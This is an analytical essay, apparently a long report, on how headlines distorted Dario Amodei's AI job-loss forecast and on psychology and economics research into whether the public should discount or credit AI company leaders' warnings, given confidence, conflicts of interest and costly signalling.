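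| SiliconANGLE, headline | set to | half of them | no figure | within five years |
| Tom's Guide, headline | will | no figure | "mass unemployment" | next five years |
| The Post Millennial, article | will likely (for unemployment) | half of them | up by 10–20 percent | next one to five years |
| Fortune, a week later | may | half of entry-level office jobs | no figure | soon |

The largest error is in the CNN video headline, which changed half of the jobs to all of them. The Post Millennial changed unemployment rising "to" 10–20% into rising "by" 10–20%. With unemployment at about 4%, a reader could take this to mean a rate of 14–24%, or less than 5% if they read the percentages as relative increases.

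People repeating the forecast tended to drop the lower ends of the ranges. Morris and Duffy both cited the 20% without the 10%. The dates also became vaguer. A CNN summary carried by the local broadcaster KRDO put the job losses and the 20% unemployment "in the near future". Nobody can check a forecast for "soon" or "the near future", whereas the original at least has an end date, May 2030.

The articles often kept more of the uncertainty than their headlines did. SiliconANGLE wrote in its headline that AI is "set to" eliminate the jobs, but in the article's first sentence that it "could" eliminate "up to half" of them. Reading the article may not fully undo the headline's impression. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2014 that a slightly misleading headline can distort what people remember and infer from an accurate article.

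All five headlines from those first reports on the forecast kept the words "Anthropic CEO", even when they left out the hedge, the lower figures or the dates. A reader who skimmed them would know that the head of an AI company had predicted something terrible for office workers, but might not know what.

Reports of the forecast continued to change a year later. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, May 2026) gave the time range as "within years". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, July 2026) restored the full one to five years, but it also referred to Amodei's "repeated warnings of an imminent white-collar bloodbath", which attributed the Axios reporters' word to him.

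Amodei had also changed his emphasis. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June, Lichtenberg reports, he warned that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Peter McCrory, the economist in the July headline, works for Amodei and wrote that month that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market. Someone who remembers only the 2025 headlines would not know about these later statements.

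### Sounding sure

Editors who cut "could" and the lower ends of the ranges made Amodei sound surer than he did in the Axios paraphrase. Psychologists have studied whether sounding sure makes a speaker more persuasive, though they studied financial advisers and witnesses rather than AI leaders.

Paul Price and Eric Stone (2004) showed people two imaginary financial advisers' forecasts of whether various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate probabilities, and the other gave more extreme ones that the results did not justify. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and think he knew more. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic, meaning that listeners treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge.

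Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge often makes sense, because people tend to be surer of things they know. It fails with someone who always sounds sure, because they would sound just as sure if they were wrong. Listeners can learn much from a person's confidence only if they have heard that person express doubt about something else.

Confidence can also make speakers less credible if they turn out to be wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. Participants initially found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who admitted doubt about a minor detail. After learning that both witnesses were wrong about that detail, they found the unsure witness more credible. People seem to care whether a speaker knows the limits of their own knowledge.

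A confident speaker's mistake can hurt their credibility only if listeners find out about it. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) varied how easily people could learn an adviser's record. When people could see the record, confident advisers who had been wrong lost credibility. When it was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the record of an adviser who sounded confident.

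Newspaper readers are usually in that second situation, since few of them will look up an AI leader's old forecasts. The jobs forecast extends to 2030, and its "could" may keep it from ever counting as a mistake. Amodei can therefore gain from sounding confident now and lose little or nothing for it later. The same is true of an independent expert who confidently predicts that nothing much will happen.

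In a 2019 study, Tenney and colleagues found that people who had conveyed confidence through their manner lost less credibility when they turned out to be wrong than people who had put it into words, because they could more easily deny having been sure. If this is also true of AI leaders, an overconfident one might risk less in a video interview than in a written forecast.

Speakers can admit uncertainty and still be believed. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants and found that advisers gained from stating their advice confidently, but not from pretending that the outcome was certain. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind advisers who gave a probability or a range. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

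Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found something similar for published statistics. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, they showed 5,780 participants figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Giving a numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but hardly reduced their trust in it or its source. Saying in words that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more, though still only slightly. Most of these figures described the present, and their uncertainty came from measurement. Nobody can measure the uncertainty in a forecast about 2030 in that way, so readers may react to it differently.

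Another weakness of verbal hedges is that people disagree about what they mean. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) tested phrases from climate reports, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Many readers took the phrase to mean something lower, even with the official definitions in front of them. "Could" has no official definition, so one reader of the jobs forecast might take it to mean a 5% chance and another a 60% chance without either misreading the sentence.

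This research suggests that Amodei would have lost little credibility by giving a probability, such as a one in four chance that unemployment reaches 10% by 2030. Headline writers would also have found it harder to report the forecast as a certainty, and other people could have checked it more easily.

### The message and the person delivering it

A news story about an AI leader's warning may change readers' minds because of who is speaking, or because it makes them think about risks. Researchers call the second effect framing, which means stressing some aspects of a subject over others. In May 2024 an American research team measured this effect without naming any speaker. One group of participants read an invented news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a second group read a similar article on its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Everyone then rated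 AI's likely effects on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life on a scale from 1 to 7.

The article on risks changed people's views more than the article on benefits did. It lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, compared with a 0.40-point increase from the article on benefits. It also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits didn't reduce that support. Both articles influenced readers without a famous name attached.

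The exact effect sizes are less certain. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply that rule to the control group, which had no article. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient than the control group, and they were certainly more attentive than someone scrolling past a headline. In an earlier experiment, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) used single sentences with pictures, which is closer to how people see most quoted claims. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after a positive one and 55% after a negative one.

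In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, that it harms the environment, or nothing at all. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist reporting on scientists' work. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The positive messages raised the rating by about 21 points and the negative ones lowered it by 29.

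The choice of speaker made almost no difference. A positive message raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. A negative message lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the speaker mattered for only one, people's preference for a fridge with AI.

The speaker may still matter for other claims about AI. Neither of these speakers had an obvious stake in what people believed, and the journalist was passing on scientists' findings, so readers may have credited the scientists both times. The result may not apply to company heads, who differ from scientists in both motive and knowledge.

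*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) comes closer to the question of AI leaders' influence. Mitts and Raviv analysed American news coverage and the cues that elites give the public about AI, and ran an experiment in a representative survey. The experiment randomly varied what media messages said and who delivered them, covering racial bias in automated decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They then measured support for regulating AI, using participants' stated attitudes and some measures closer to actual behaviour.

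The experiment's public summary describes this design but gives no results and doesn't list the speakers, and Mitts (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in July 2025. According to a Columbia Data Science Institute profile of Raviv, information about AI from trusted, nonpartisan sources can significantly shift people's views, but the profile draws on several of her projects and doesn't tie the finding to this experiment. Even if the finding does come from this experiment, it would be weak evidence about AI leaders, whom most Americans distrust.

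Two surveys from 2026 are more directly about AI leaders. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters statements by prominent people without naming the speakers. Altman's statement that faster scientific progress through AI could make the future "vastly better than the present" drew 38% agreement and 18% disagreement. The investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation drew 32% agreement and 31% disagreement. Pope Leo's call for AI builders to use moral judgement drew the most agreement, at 60%.

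These figures show how people react to the words alone, not how Altman's name changes the reaction to his. The pope's statement may have won because it is hard to disagree with, whoever says it.

Engagious (2026), a consultancy, tested messages in favour of AI regulation. The first version used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious did not test the same warning from independent experts, so conservatives may have been rejecting the three men, the idea of catastrophe, or both. Participants supported the six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so the warning may not have been needed to win their support.

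## Do people discount speakers who have something to gain?

Psychologists have long studied whether people reject a message because of who delivers it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had history students at Yale read articles on four disputed questions. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. For some students it ended with the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and for others with the name of *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had said the same of *Pravda*.

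The students learned the facts about equally well whichever name they saw, but the name affected their opinions. Across the four topics, the share who moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the share who moved away from it, was 23% for trusted sources and about 7% for distrusted ones. On submarines, the figures were 36% and zero. On whether television would close cinemas, a movie-gossip columnist whom few students trusted was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine, so a distrusted name doesn't always weaken a claim.

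These results come from only 61 students, the ones who attended all three sessions. Hovland and Weiss also had no group that read the articles without a name, so nobody can tell how much Oppenheimer's name made the articles more persuasive and how much *Pravda*'s made them less so. The students probably distrusted *Pravda* for political reasons, not because it stood to make money from submarines, so the result applies only loosely to AI leaders.

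### When people forget who said it

Four weeks later the Yale students answered the questions again. The net movement had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland had seen a similar delayed gain in wartime research on an American army film, and he and his colleagues had named it the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students had stopped connecting what they read with where it came from, though more than half could still name the source when asked.

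Later research suggests that if people distrust an AI leader's claim, it is generally unlikely to become more persuasive over the following weeks. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of data from experiments that measured opinions at least twice after a message. Among people who had learned something discrediting about the message or its source, agreement rose over time by 0.08 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. It rose by the same amount among people who had read no message, and fell by 0.21 among people who had heard from a trusted source. The gap between trusted and distrusted speakers therefore tends to close because trusted speakers' messages lose influence over time.

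A discredited message does become more persuasive over time under narrower conditions. The message must be persuasive to begin with, the discrediting information must come after it and cancel most of its effect at first, and people must have enough knowledge and motivation to think the message through. In such cases, agreement later rose by about 0.25. The rise also depended on the kind of discrediting information. Agreement later rose by 0.22 after a note that the message was false, but by only 0.02 when the message was discredited only by an untrustworthy source.

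News about AI leaders rarely meets these conditions. A headline that begins "Anthropic CEO" gives the source before the claim, which is the wrong order for a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that people can't think of one without the other. Amodei and the danger of AI may be linked this way for people who follow AI news. Forgetting the speaker therefore probably explains little of why so many people distrust AI leaders and still worry about AI.

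It could matter more on social media, where someone may watch an exciting clip and only later read a reply pointing out that the speaker sells AI. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) applied the same idea to warning labels on fake news and found that the labels helped only briefly.

A simpler explanation is that people never fully discounted the claims. In Kumkale and Albarracín's data, people were less persuaded by a message when they had a reason to doubt it, but immediately after reading it they still agreed with it more than people who had not read it, by 0.19 standard deviations.

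Trusted speakers can also become more persuasive over time. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) tested this in three experiments in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*. According to the Illinois News Bureau, participants read one advertisement with a political party's arguments and another introducing its candidates. When participants focused on the candidates, weak arguments from credible candidates became more persuasive later, apparently because participants remembered the candidates better than the arguments. Something similar could happen to an admirer of Altman who remembers an impressive interview but not its reasoning.

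### Advisers who profit from a wrong answer

Students distrusted *Pravda* in general. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied a conflict of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by paying some people to mislead others. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. In it, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played six rounds with six jars of coins worth between $10 and $27.

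Some students acted as advisers and others as estimators. The advisers could examine each jar closely, and they knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenters passed it to a randomly chosen estimator. The estimator then saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds and guessed its value. Estimators earned more for more accurate guesses.

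The experimenters paid some advisers more when the estimator was accurate and others, who had a conflict of interest, more when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators whose advisers had a conflict saw a note disclosing it in large bold type directly under the suggestion, and the rest were not told. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
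|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Their suggestions rose by $4.00, but the estimators discounted them by only $2.47 more. The estimators' errors grew by about 30%, and they earned about a fifth less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict of interest. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right partly by luck, because students tended to undervalue the coins and the inflated advice pulled the average up towards the truth. Individual guesses missed by more.

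The advisers' extra exaggeration was statistically significant, but the estimators' extra discounting was not (p = 0.11), and the drop in earnings just missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.052).

Cain and the same two colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people either advised on or estimated the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and estimators took off $11,000, roughly a third of the excess over the advice given without a conflict. Advisers who had to disclose the conflict suggested about $255,000, and estimators took off $26,000, about half of the excess. Estimators who were told about the conflict still earned over a third less than those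 from whom it was hidden.

Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure. They may expect listeners to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate, or they may feel less guilty because the listener has been warned. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report mixed support for the first reason. Among advisers who changed their advice after disclosure, many exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they feared listeners would dismiss an extreme number. They report stronger support for the second reason, because participants judged biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

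An AI leader who expects readers to discount a forecast has the same reason to inflate it. But unlike the students, who were anonymous, AI leaders speak on the record to investors, regulators and the public, and can lose credibility with any of them. Nobody has shown that AI leaders exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say.

The listeners' mistake seems more likely to carry over. People who hear a number tend to stay near it even when they have reason to ignore it, which psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore tested this with 112 students who answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. The students first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that it came from someone trying to push their answer up or down, and others read that it was randomly generated. Their answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings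 made no significant difference. Likewise, a reader who would otherwise have forecast 5% unemployment may say 8% after seeing Amodei's 10–20%, even if they think he is selling something.

### When disclosure works better, and when it works worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to take bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two die rolls for prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, but some advisers would profit only if the chooser picked the worse one. Of the people advised to pick the worse roll, 52% did so when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% did so when the adviser disclosed it. After a disclosure, people trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and didn't want to seem to accuse anyone of corruption.

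This pressure to follow the advice was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people chose in private, and when they had time to think. All three conditions usually hold for newspaper readers, unlike people listening to an AI leader in a meeting, so the result probably has little bearing on quoted claims.

In 2018, Sunita Sah, Prashant Malaviya and Debora Thompson reported experiments in which disclosing a conflict of interest in a blog post could increase trust. Readers who didn't think hard about the disclosure took the blogger's connection to a company as a sign of expertise, while readers who thought carefully became more suspicious. The title "OpenAI CEO" also conveys both a stake in the company and inside knowledge, and someone skimming a headline may notice the inside knowledge but overlook the stake.

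Later work also found exceptions to the finding that disclosure leads advisers to give worse advice. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict of interest often avoided the conflict when they could. In a 2019 paper, Sah found that disclosure can reduce bias if it reminds advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. Neither remedy fits AI leaders well. They can't simply avoid the conflict, because their careers and reputations depend on their companies, and no professional code governs their forecasts.

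Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a 2021 paper, reviews laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. It reports that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drugs, both branded and generic, while the 2012 federal law hardly changed the average payment and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

A second opinion can help listeners more than a warning can. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who received a single piece of advice from someone with a conflict of interest took it almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict, but only if they saw both pieces of advice at once, they knew which adviser had the conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A news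 story that quotes an independent expert beside an AI leader can meet the first two conditions if the reporter explains each person's interests. The third is harder to meet because few readers can tell whether a forecast about 2030 is biased.

### Doctors and investors

People who often deal with interested sources can discount them heavily. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (a government agency), or no one as its funder. The doctors noticed the difference in rigour, and they also trusted company-funded trials less. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government agency had.

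The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones. That seems too much for the rigorous trials, since a good design limits how far a sponsor can skew the result. The doctors may have learned a rule about drug companies and applied it even when they had better evidence. Someone who dismisses everything an AI leader says, including a test result that outsiders have checked, makes the same mistake.

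Investors differ in how much they discount stock analysts' ratings. Analysts often work for banks that want business from the companies being rated, and their ratings are generous. Cain cites research in which "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade. An investor who knows this should treat a "buy" rating as only mildly positive and a "hold" as negative.

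Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2007) used New York Stock Exchange trading records to see which investors discounted stock analysts' ratings. Large investors bought after a "strong buy", showed no particular reaction to a "buy", and sold after a "hold". They discounted the ratings even more when the analyst's firm had helped the company sell its shares. Small investors took the ratings literally, buying after both "buy" and "strong buy" and not selling after "hold".

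Malmendier and Shanthikumar consider two explanations, that learning about analysts' incentives took small investors too much effort and that small investors were naive about those incentives. Only the second could apply to most readers of AI news, because they can tell without research that the head of Anthropic has a stake in the company. But knowing that a speaker has a stake doesn't tell readers how much it distorts what the speaker says. Large investors could learn this by comparing thousands of recommendations with what later happened to the shares. Readers of AI forecasts have far fewer results to learn from, which makes them more like the small investors, though many start out more suspicious.

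### The same message about AI from two sources

None of these experiments concerned AI, but Brodeur and colleagues tested messages about AI and the environment. The messages were about equally persuasive whether they came from scientists or the news media. Their wording and the participants' other answers help show how broadly this result applies.

The positive paragraph gave an estimate that AI could cut buildings' energy use by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with other policies. The negative one contained a warning that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each paragraph had two versions, which were almost identical except for the source they cited. One cited "a recent scientific study" or an analysis by a scientist, the other cited "a recent news article", and each linked to a real publication. The news versions didn't mention scientists,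 so readers would have had to follow the link or guess that scientists had produced the figures.

Before reading anything, participants rated their trust in information from various sources from 0 to 100. In the group that read no message, average trust was 74 for scientists and 47 for the news media. Despite this gap, the scientific versions had no clear advantage. Given the margins of error, the true difference could be up to about ten points on a 200-point scale, which is still well below the effect of the messages themselves.

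Negative messages also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 11 points, although the text was only about electricity. They increased support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points and made people expect to use chatbots less. Positive messages increased support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. The source had a weak effect except on the question about AI fridges, and that exception may mean nothing. With 14 outcomes and two kinds of message, chance alone would probably produce at least one such result. A sentence in the paper's discussion implies that the source mattered, but it contradicts the results and the abstract and is probably missing the word "not".

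Brodeur and colleagues cite a similar finding from 2019, when Hafner and two co-authors tested advice on home heating from four messengers. The messengers differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, but only the content of the message affected people's choices.

These results may differ from the Yale students' because the gap in trust between the sources was smaller. Americans trust scientists more than the news, but few distrust the news as much as the students distrusted *Pravda*. The paragraphs also contained many specific figures, which may have given people enough information to judge the claims without considering the source.

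### Company heads and independent experts

No published experiment appears to have compared what people believe when the same claim about AI comes from a company head and when it comes from an independent expert. The experiments by Brodeur and colleagues and by Mitts and Raviv come closest, but neither is known to have included a company head.

The other evidence suggests that people who distrust AI companies would at first find a claim less persuasive from a company head than from an expert, though it would still have some effect. This gap would probably shrink over the following weeks, mainly because the expert's claim would become less persuasive. This is only a guess, because some readers might believe the company head more if they value an AI leader's inside knowledge more than they worry about what the leader has to gain.

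An experiment testing whether people discount speakers who have something to gain could be inexpensive. Brodeur and colleagues paid participants 75 cents each, or about $1,700 for 2,300 responses.

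## Does a company head's warning about their own product count for more?

If people discount speakers who stand to gain from a claim, they should give extra credit to speakers who stand to lose from it. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966 by having students read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal changed few minds when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly uses the experiment to illustrate how people come to trust someone who seems to have nothing to gain.

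An AI leader who calls AI dangerous looks a little like the criminal who wants tougher courts. But listeners also ask why the speaker is saying it. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment on this question by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor argued for the overhaul in a speech. Some participants learned whether he had been connected with industry or with environmental groups. Others learned whether his audience was company workers or a mix of environmentalists and businesspeople who lived off tourism.

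The lawyer was less persuasive when he said what people expected, for one of two reasons. If he came from the environmental side, participants thought he was sincere but that his background had skewed his view of the facts, which the researchers called knowledge bias. If he was speaking to environmentalists, participants thought he was telling them what they wanted to hear, which the researchers called reporting bias. Most arguments about AI leaders are about whether the leaders believe their own warnings, which is a question of reporting bias. A listener who decides that they do can still suspect that their background has skewed their view of the facts.

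Wood lists nine earlier studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and changed more minds, along with two that did not get the predicted results. But people tend to reject positions far from their own, so she predicted that they would attribute an extreme statement to bias even when it was surprising from that speaker. If so, someone who finds the idea of AI killing everyone absurd will suspect a sales pitch even if the warning hurts the seller.

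Later experiments support the basic effect but complicate it. Adam Berinsky (2015) tested corrections of the rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels". A correction from a Republican politician, whose party gained from the rumour, worked well with supporters of both parties. Richard Petty and colleagues (2001) found that people are surprised when a speaker goes against their own interest, and so examine the arguments more closely. This helps the speaker if the arguments are good but hurts if they are weak.

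None of these experiments involved AI leaders. In most of them the speaker's interest was obvious, as with a criminal who would lose from tougher courts, but people disagree about whether Amodei loses from warning about AI.

### The case that the leaders mean it

President Trump has asked why AI leaders would want regulation that, if strongly implemented, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). He suspects a conspiracy, but anyone who agrees that strong regulation would ruin these companies has a reason to take their leaders more seriously, as the students did with the criminal.

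Warnings can hurt the companies whose leaders make them. In March 2026 Axios cited an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, and reported that several AI chief executives privately feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, complained that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Warnings can also lose a company allies in government and among its suppliers. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, reports that the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the industry depends on, pressed Amodei at the White House about his warnings.

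In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes the fullest case that company leaders' warnings are sincere. He points to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not yet work in tech, discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried that competing companies would neglect safety and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

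Amodei had no company to promote in 2013, and the presentation to executives was not meant for the public, so it is very unlikely that he invented the danger to sell Claude. This evidence bears less on other AI leaders, and it doesn't explain why he chose September 2026 to repeat the warning so forcefully. A sceptic could also argue that a man who has worried about superintelligence for 13 years is sincere but perhaps too ready to read new events as confirmation.

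Alexander's other evidence comes from people with less to gain. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have warned of catastrophe. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The mistake hardly weakens the argument, because Hinton quit to give the warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

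### The case that danger sells

When a company head warns that their product could end the world, they also imply that it is capable enough to do office work. Axios described this logic in March, writing that warnings that frighten consumers can attract investors and big business customers, and that they suggest only a few companies can build AI safely. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before, at a valuation of $380 billion.

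A reputation for safety also helps a company hire, and talent may be the scarcest thing in AI. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He offers this as proof that good behaviour spreads through the industry, but he is also admitting that Anthropic benefits from looking responsible.

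In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For example, if every developer had to spend $20 million a year on safety tests, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has a stake in this argument too.

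Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing tech executives' manifestos, reaches a similar conclusion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), though he thinks Amodei believes what he says. He doesn't give Altman or Musk the same credit. Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, thinks public fear has made it impossible for tech executives to oppose all regulation, so each is trying to get into "the driver's seat".

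The simplest version of the capture theory does not easily explain the positions of the other big companies. If strict rules protected all of them from start-ups, they should all want strict rules. Yet Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected an industry-wide slowdown and said competition would make models safe, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Huang has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can", as one would expect from someone who sells them chips. Karpf's narrower version, in which the rules favour Anthropic over its large rivals, fits these statements better.

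Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, makes a related complaint about the critics. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's example of Meta, which tells investors that it is extraordinarily good at getting people to buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta controls minds is repeating its sales pitch. On a Vice podcast, Vinsel and the hosts applied the idea to claims that AI will kill us all.

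If Vinsel is right that a particular critic is repeating an AI leader's claim, the critic's agreement adds no evidence for it, just as a follower's agreement adds none for a guru's claim. But someone has to check where the critic got the idea. People were arguing about superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so at least some of the fear did not start as advertising. The term "criti-hype" better describes a columnist who repeats Amodei's timeline without asking what supports it.

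### When a warning is costly to fake

Economists who study signalling would say that a signal is informative only if sending it would hurt the sender more if it were false. Buyers can learn something about a car from a five-year guarantee because the maker of a bad car would have to pay for far more repairs. By that standard, a warning isn't necessarily honest just because it harms the speaker's interests, though people often argue that it must be.

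Suppose a warning would bring an AI company $100 million in investment and lose it $60 million in sales. The company would gain $40 million whether or not the danger is real, so the warning is no evidence of danger, even though it loses the company sales. Now suppose outside testers could expose an invented danger, which would cost the company another $80 million. The company would then lose $40 million if its leader had made the danger up but still gain $40 million if the leader was honest, so the warning would be some evidence of danger. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters whether AI leaders also do things that would hurt their companies more if the danger were made up.

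One is giving outsiders access. In September Amodei committed Anthropic, regardless of what its rivals did, to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, so that they could report incidents and check how the company trains its models. By November Anthropic had begun working with them. The evaluators are similar to the tester in the example, because they could say so if they found nothing alarming. Karpf doubts that they would be free to. He asks who would pay them, and expects that they will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic after sitting beside its much better-paid staff. He points out that banks accept resident supervisors because the law requires it, and quotes another critic's view that Anthropic could revoke the evaluators' authority at any time. Revoking it would embarrass Anthropic, so the commitment has some value as a signal, though less than a legal duty would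 have.

Delaying a product looks more expensive, but investors don't seem to have minded when Anthropic did it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security. He called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares then rose about 7% when the market opened.

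One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have been buying because of rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. But if a delay for safety does raise the share price, even a leader who didn't believe in the danger would have a reason to announce one. Outsiders also can't tell a cautious delay from a training run that was late anyway. The staff moves are harder to fake, because more than 100 people know whether they have changed jobs. But some of their new work would benefit the company anyway, since it makes the models harder to steal.

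How much a company gives up also matters. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days. It may reasonably fear falling behind rivals who don't wait at all, but two weeks is also what a company would offer if it wanted credit for the idea while giving up as little as possible. Many people who share Amodei's fears are unimpressed. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

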